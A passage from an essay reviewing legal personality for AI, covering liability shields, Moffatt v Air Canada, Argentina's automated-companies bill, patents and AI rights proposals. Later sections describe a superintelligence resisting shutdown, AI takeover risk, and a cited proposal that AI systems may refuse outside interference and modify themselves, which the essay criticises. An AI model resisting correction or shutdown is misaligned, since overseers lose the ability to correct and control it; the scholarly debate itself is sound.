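These figures assume that the crashes are unrelated. The other main problem Zucca raises is that many AI entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. If a software fault made every taxi crash on the same icy morning, the victims would lose $200 million and the fleet would still have $5 million. Insurance has the same difficulty because it relies on pooling risks that don't all materialise together. The model's developer is the one who could prevent such a disaster, but according to Zucca, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm under current rules.

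Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who never chose to invest and cannot set a price for the risk. Regulators make such lenders keep at least 5% of the risk so that they have some reason to check the loans. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all the loss the businesses using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full harm from its defects.

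He also warns against copying the capital rules for insurers, who must hold enough to survive a year with 99.5% probability. A shared failure with less than a 0.5% chance of happening may hardly affect the required capital. The developer then gains almost nothing by making even a terrible failure of this kind rarer.

Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities can work on three conditions. The law must add up liability across all the entities that one person controls. Developers must be liable for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to pay for it. Regulators must judge capital rules by the incentives they create, not only by whether the entity is likely to stay solvent.

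These conditions are demanding, and they mostly restore the liability that separate personality removed. A separate fund could still be useful, because it might keep the taxi's money away from the owner's other creditors. But once owners are liable for all their entities together and developers are liable for defects in their systems, little of the shield remains, and many businesses would have little reason to want AI persons.

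### Does Chesterman's own alternative avoid the problem?

Chesterman's fallback is to use existing legal forms, which could mean incorporating each autonomous vehicle or medical device. But he also observes that the likely beneficiaries would be producers and users, who would escape some or all liability, so his own objection applies to his fallback. An ordinary company that owns one taxi and $50,000 gives its owner the same $500 incentive to make the repair.

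New York taxi owners used companies to limit their liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a cab sued a man who held shares in ten companies, each owning two cabs with the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that dividing a fleet among companies was not enough by itself to make the shareholder personally liable.

Existing companies have some advantages over a new type of person. Courts have long experience with them, they usually have human directors, and established rules govern their accounts and insolvency. A victim would be less likely to face a legal vacuum like the one the Tin Council's creditors met. But companies still shield the people behind them, and Chesterman's case against AI persons would be stronger if he had added that the owners of AI companies should have to carry proper insurance.

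### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a company tried to avoid responsibility for its AI system even though no legislation had made the system a legal person. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly replied that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. When Moffatt applied, Air Canada refused and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

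The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which hears small claims, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

The case is good evidence that companies will try to shift blame to their software when they can, but weaker evidence that legal personality would let them succeed. If a human employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline would probably still have had to pay.

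### Argentina's automated companies

In 2026 Argentina's government proposed using companies for the sort of arrangement Chesterman warned about. On 29 May it sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. A summary by the law firm Marval, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, explains that a company could do business through AI agents or other autonomous systems without any employees. Such a company would have to include "Automated" in its name.

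President Javier Milei went further in the *Financial Times* on 4 June. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that he described a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, which could have human shareholders but would not need any. That sounds like Bayern's zero-member company, with government support. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, thought the press had overstated what the bill contained. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), he pointed out that AI still has no legal personality in Argentina, though he would grant it in order to regulate AI.

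The bill is clearer about a related form, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs on blockchain software and whose members hold digital tokens. A DAO's administrators must be human, and they are personally liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers and breaches of the law. The DAO pays for harm that the software causes out of its own assets, so if the administrators have behaved properly and the assets run out, the victim bears the remaining loss.

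Other parts of the bill would make it easier to shield the people behind a company. A company of any type could have a single member, and single-member companies could own one another, which would help anyone who wanted to divide a business as Zucca describes. The bill would also abolish general and limited partnerships, in which at least some partners have unlimited liability. The word "Automated" is a useful warning to a supplier, as "Ltd" is, but it doesn't help a pedestrian.

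Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, defended it in the Senate on 24 June. According to Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, he saw no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others. That may be true of the software, but a company's safety also depends on what its owners stand to lose. In the taxi example, the same vehicle becomes more dangerous when its owner stops paying for crashes.

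Critics repeatedly raised liability. In *¿Quién responde si una empresa manejada por IA causa un daño?*, Grispo (2026) argues, much as Chesterman does, that company law has always relied on identifiable humans behind the legal fiction, and that without them legal personality may become too strong a shield. He writes that a customer harmed by an automated finance company needs someone responsible, assets that a court can seize and at least a minimal explanation of what happened.

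At a Senate hearing on 11 August, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen agreed that the 1972 law needed replacing but said this bill served only to limit business owners' liability. The Senate's own account, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, also reports testimony in favour. The head of the financial intelligence unit testified that the bill would keep the existing controls on money laundering. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, argued that founders were leaving Argentina for places with more modern company law, such as Delaware. His argument is the traditional one for limited liability and is reasonable, but it does not explain why accident victims should bear the losses.

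In La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026), Senator Daniel Bensusán, the vice-chair of the committee, made the same complaint as Nissen, that nobody would answer for harm caused by an AI company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided to amend the bill after the objections, and that the main change would concern automated companies. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies, but with human responsibility, identification of the real owners and safeguards for third parties.

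The government's bill had still not become law in late September, when experts interviewed by the news agency EFE called the plan a "laboratory of artificial impunity". ABC Color published the EFE report as *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

### American bans

Some American states deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho has done so since 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. These laws would defeat the argument that a chatbot is a separate person responsible for its own statements. But in Bayern's scheme and Argentina's bill, the legal person is the company and the AI system only runs it, so a ban on AI personhood does not obviously apply. It also doesn't stop the owner of 100 self-driving taxis from setting up 100 ordinary companies.

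## Could an AI system deserve legal personality?

Chesterman's fourth claim is that no present AI system deserves legal personality for its own sake. He calls many practical arguments for AI personality "too complex" because he thinks they depend on an unstated belief that some system does deserve it, or soon will.

### The android fallacy

The android fallacy is the mistake of treating a machine as human because it looks or talks like one. Chesterman connects this fallacy with Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that we might call a computer intelligent if it could pass for a human in a written conversation. In the 1960s, a simple program called Eliza played a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Some users insisted that Eliza had understood them even after they learned how it worked. Later experiments found that people more readily attribute moral sense to a machine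 if it has a humanlike body, speaks ordinary language or merely has a name.

To Chesterman, legal scholars who want to put "robot criminals" on trial seem more eager to punish a humanoid robot than a household appliance or a program running in the cloud, and he sees no principled reason for the difference. He suspects that some opponents of AI personality commit the same fallacy. In 2018, hundreds of experts signed an open letter against the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons. They warned that a legal status modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights, but this assumes that such a status must include all of those rights.

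So a humanlike manner is bad evidence that an AI system deserves legal personality. This doesn't mean that no system could deserve it, and one that did might look like a rack of servers rather than a person.

### People and chimpanzees

The law has often denied legal recognition to people who deserved it. It treated slaves as property. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that a husband and wife were one person, the husband. Colonists compared indigenous peoples to animals in order to take their land. This history is a reason not to rely on the law's present categories, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. The law ignored the obvious humanity of slaves and wives, whereas people disagree about what an AI system is.

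Animals are a closer comparison. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asked New York courts to free four captive chimpanzees through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. It argued that chimpanzees are autonomous, self-aware and highly intelligent. In 2014 an appeal court did not dispute this but refused, reasoning that rights come with duties under a kind of social contract and that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Chesterman calls this reasoning curious, because infants and people in comas can't bear duties either, yet the law counts them as persons. In a parallel case in 2017, the court replied that infants and comatose people are still human. He considers that circular, since the question was why being human should matter.

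New York's highest court declined to hear a further appeal in 2018, though one judge, Eugene Fahey, wrote that a chimpanzee is certainly not "merely a thing". Chesterman concludes that if the law will not recognise our nearest evolutionary relatives as legal persons, the outlook for AI is poor.

This is plausible as a prediction about judges, but the 2014 court's reasoning would support personhood for some AI systems better than for the chimpanzees, because an AI agent can perform a contract or follow a rule. Gabriel Hallevy similarly argues that although animals resemble us more in their emotions, AI's rationality is the better basis for personhood. Chesterman answers that it is a crime to torture a chimpanzee but not a computer, so the two evidently have different value in law. He does expect laws against abusing "social robots", which people grow fond of, but thinks social attitudes will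 shape those laws more than the robots' inner workings will.

### Authors and inventors

Chesterman thinks the strongest current case for AI rights on inherent grounds is that AI systems should own what they create, because a human who wrote the same song or designed the same device would own it.

Most countries' copyright law requires a human author. Copyright is usually meant to encourage people to create, but machines need only electricity to produce work, as the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson remarked in 1986. Legislators who want to protect machine-made works can give the rights to a human. Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. The protection lasts 50 years, rather than until 70 years after the author's death, and that person has no right to be named as the author. In 2019 a Chinese court protected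 a financial report written by Dreamwriter, a program owned by the technology company Tencent, and ordered a company that had copied it to pay 1,500 yuan. Neither the British law nor the Chinese ruling required the software to be a legal person.

Patents are harder, because an inventor must have conceived the invention. If no human did, there may be no patent. In July 2019 Stephen Thaler tested this by applying to the British, European and American patent offices for patents on a food container and a device for attracting attention. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and all three offices refused. The British office accepted that DABUS had made the inventions but said the law required an inventor to be a natural person. The American office relied partly on a dictionary definition of "whoever". The European office rejected a comparison between AI systems and employees, because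 AI systems "are owned".

Chesterman agrees that this was the law, but he is uneasy that the offices relied so heavily on the wording of the rules. The remark about ownership reminds him of older laws that subordinated people held as property.

Courts have since mostly agreed with the patent offices. In *Thaler v Vidal* (2022) a US federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under American patent law, and the UK Supreme Court read the British statute the same way in December 2023. An Australian judge ruled in Thaler's favour in 2021, but a larger panel of the same court reversed the decision in 2022. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, though its patent office does not examine whether an invention merits one. In *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025) another US appeals court held that copyright also requires a human author.

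These courts were interpreting statutes, which legislatures can change, and they did not decide whether a machine could deserve a reward. DABUS is a weak test of that question because its creators acknowledged that the prospect of a patent was unlikely to motivate it, and Thaler was the person who stood to gain.

Chesterman admits that the law may eventually have no better reason for preferring human creativity than speciesism, a preference for one's own species whatever other beings are like. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had already come close to saying this openly about AI personality in general. He adds that if AI systems become so sophisticated that speciesism is our strongest defence, we may have to worry about our own status instead of theirs. His refusal therefore depends on what machines are like now, and he does not think they are undeserving in principle.

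### Law as moral education

In 2020 Chesterman also considered whether legal personality might protect humans from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Humans could try to control it with a kill switch, but a system with nearly any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and a superintelligence might manage to prevent it. Many writers would rather ensure that it shares human values.

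Chesterman considers bringing AI systems into the legal system early, since law partly serves to educate its subjects morally. Their values might then develop alongside ours, and a later superintelligence might keep those values. He admits that treating machines well does not guarantee that they will treat us well in return. He presents the idea as a thought experiment that might become more urgent if a realistic path to superintelligence emerged.

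In 2020 Chesterman called general AI, meaning AI with the range of human abilities, science fiction for the present, and wrote that most serious researchers saw no path to it in the near future. That view is out of date. AI systems now carry out long and varied tasks with little supervision, and companies are racing to build human-level AI, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. By Chesterman's own standard, his thought experiment now deserves serious consideration as a policy.

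Salib and Goldstein support a different version of it. They expect human-level AI systems to have goals that humans do not want, which would put the two in competition and could lead to catastrophic violence. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib argues that the risk would be lower if AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue. Roughly, an AI that can profit from trade has something to lose by attacking. This is more robust than moral education because it works even if the AI never shares our values. However, the AI must expect humans to keep their promises, and it must gain more from trading than from taking over, which a superintelligence might not.

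*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that AI systems should have a right to modify themselves and refuse any outside interference. But if a system's values were bad, this right would prevent its developers from correcting them.

### Guardianship today, openness tomorrow

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, a draft book chapter from January, Chesterman (2026) kept his main conclusions and repeated his warnings about the android fallacy and about companies using their machines to avoid responsibility. He has become warier of comparing AI with slaves and other oppressed people, because he thinks the comparison risks trivialising the achievement of human rights.

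He adds four options for lawmakers:

- Reserve legal personality by statute for humans and their institutions.
- Make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines. He calls this the "neo-Butlerian" model, after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.
- Let AI systems act for humans in limited fields such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name.
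- Agree an international charter, so that no country destabilises the law elsewhere by recognising or rejecting AI persons on its own.

Chesterman presents these as graded options, reasoning that personality need not be all or nothing, but none of them gives an AI system even partial personality. They offer legislators little help in deciding whether an AI system might own property but have no right to liberty.

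Chesterman's position is "guardianship today, openness tomorrow". For now, AI systems remain property, and the people who make and use them remain responsible. If a system ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability, the law might have to recognise it. He writes that no system yet displays evidence of consciousness, and that AI is good at "correlation, not comprehension".

The first remark is too confident. Chesterman says in the same chapter that we do not understand consciousness even in ourselves, and scientists have no generally accepted way to detect it in a machine. It would be safer to say that nobody knows what would count as good evidence. The second remark is hard to reconcile with systems that can negotiate agreements and hack into computers by themselves, though these abilities do not prove that the systems are conscious.

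Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that tests alone will never settle whether an AI is conscious, because someone always has to interpret the results. They are wary of the campaign to protect AI, but their argument is also a problem for Chesterman. If no test can show that a machine is conscious, a machine may never be able to meet his condition for legal personality, even though he is open to the idea in principle.

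His condition is also open to the objection he raised against the New York court's reasoning about chimpanzees. He would require a machine to feel obligation and explain why it acts as it does, and an infant can do neither. He could reply that infants qualify by being human and only newcomers have to pass a test, but that is close to the reply he called circular.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) offers a different test, based on the philosopher John Rawls's two "moral powers": a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise a view of what is good in life. On this account, current AI systems lack these powers, but future ones will probably have them. The test depends on how a machine reasons about values rather than what it feels. That reasoning might be easier to study, although people would still disagree about whether a machine held its values in the right way.

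### Company law or human rights law?

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that Chesterman's fallback of using companies would not work for advanced systems that resemble humans. They agree that today's systems should remain objects in law.

Critics object that a company is a set of rights and duties among people, while an AI system is a physical thing. The law can create a company connected with an AI system, but it can't turn the system into a company, just as it can't turn a grandfather into his art supply shop. The grandfather can run the shop, but an AI system that remained an object would have no right to control the company created in its name.

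The second objection is that a company's rights are derogable, meaning that the state can take them away. A court can ignore a company's separate personality or dissolve the company altogether. Such rights would be useless as protection against slavery, for instance, because a right against slavery must be one that nobody can remove.

Finally, companies' rights are a poor model for the rights an AI system might deserve. Companies have no right to liberty. They also cannot vote, and should not, because people who controlled several companies would then have several votes.

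Alexander and colleagues prefer legal identity, the official recognition that someone is a person in her own right. Humans usually get it through birth registration, and it brings basic rights such as the rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery. Under their proposal, the state would recognise suitable AI systems in the same way. They also reject the idea that a system could start with company-style personality and progress to legal identity. This conflicts with the suggestion by Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor that AI might acquire personality by degrees.

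Their argument rests on the coherence of the law, which they think will suffer when people want to marry their companion robots, free them or leave them money. It doesn't assume that AI systems will be conscious. This is the weakest part of the case, because a legislature can refuse to let people marry robots without making the law incoherent, just as it doesn't let them marry their dogs. The objections to company-style personality are better, but they matter only if an AI system deserves rights for its own sake. A company may work well for a victim who just wants a defendant with money.

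### Rights with an off-switch

Opponents of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, worry that these rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law could recognise some AI systems as natural persons and still require each one to have an off-switch.

They assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, like the human right to life. A kill switch, which permanently deletes the system, would threaten that right. An off-switch only pauses the system and saves its current state and its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so that it can resume later. Pausing it restricts its liberty. The law already lets states restrict human liberty for public safety, through quarantine or detention before trial, if they follow a fair procedure.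 A paused AI might lose less than a detained human, who has to live through the detention.

This is convincing for a short pause, but a permanent one is hard to distinguish from deletion. Retraining is also difficult because engineers often correct a system by changing its weights, while Alexander and Simon suggest that the right to continued existence might include a right to keep a single, intact identity. A court might then have to decide how much retraining turns one person into another.

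A legal right to use the switch also does not guarantee that the switch will work. In his 2026 chapter, Chesterman warns that a superintelligence might predict and defeat any attempt to restrain it. Alexander and Simon differ from him mainly about control, because they think a powerful AI with rights might be more willing to cooperate, and so easier to manage, than one that humans treat as property. They would also expect an AI person to have moral principles and keep its promises, so a system that could not be aligned with human values would probably not qualify. Like Chesterman, they do not think current systems qualify, and they do not recommend building ones that would.

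### Copies, votes and control

Bryson would refuse AI personality more firmly than Chesterman does. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, a short blog post from May 2026, Bryson writes that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, whereas Chesterman leaves that possibility open. The post doesn't argue for this claim and refers readers to longer papers.

Her argument about copying is stronger. If people can manufacture something quickly and in large numbers, she writes, giving it responsibility makes it "a vector of power for capital". Whoever could afford the most machines would control the most legal persons. Alexander and Simon suggest that a lasting identity may be easier to establish for a robot that does all its remembering and thinking in its own body and can't be backed up. That would help a court tell one robot from another, but a rich owner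 could still build many of them.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, also reject AI personality. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that natural personality requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness these systems had would be the wrong kind, partly because they increasingly resemble swarms, with no single enduring subject to hold the rights. They disagree with Chesterman mainly about how much consciousness would be enough, rather than whether it matters.

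They also fear losing control. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) points out that if AI systems could vote, they would soon be able to outvote humans by being copied. Chesterman could answer that legal persons need not all have the same rights, and that companies cannot vote. But Hoel argues that AI systems would use whatever rights they had to get more, and that unlike companies they can argue for themselves. He expects AI-run companies, which Delaware is considering, to be a shortcut to more rights, because American companies already have many of the rights of people and can spend money to influence elections. An AI running such a company would decide how to use those rights.

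This is a prediction, and legislatures could prevent some of it by limiting what AI-run companies may do. Hoel and Aguirre recommend keeping AI systems under human control, registering them, and making their decisions readable by courts. They also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" designs, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Chesterman would wait to see whether a machine ever deserves recognition, while Hoel and Aguirre would try to avoid building one that does. Developers would need to know which designs can be conscious to do that reliably, and scientists do not yet agree on that.
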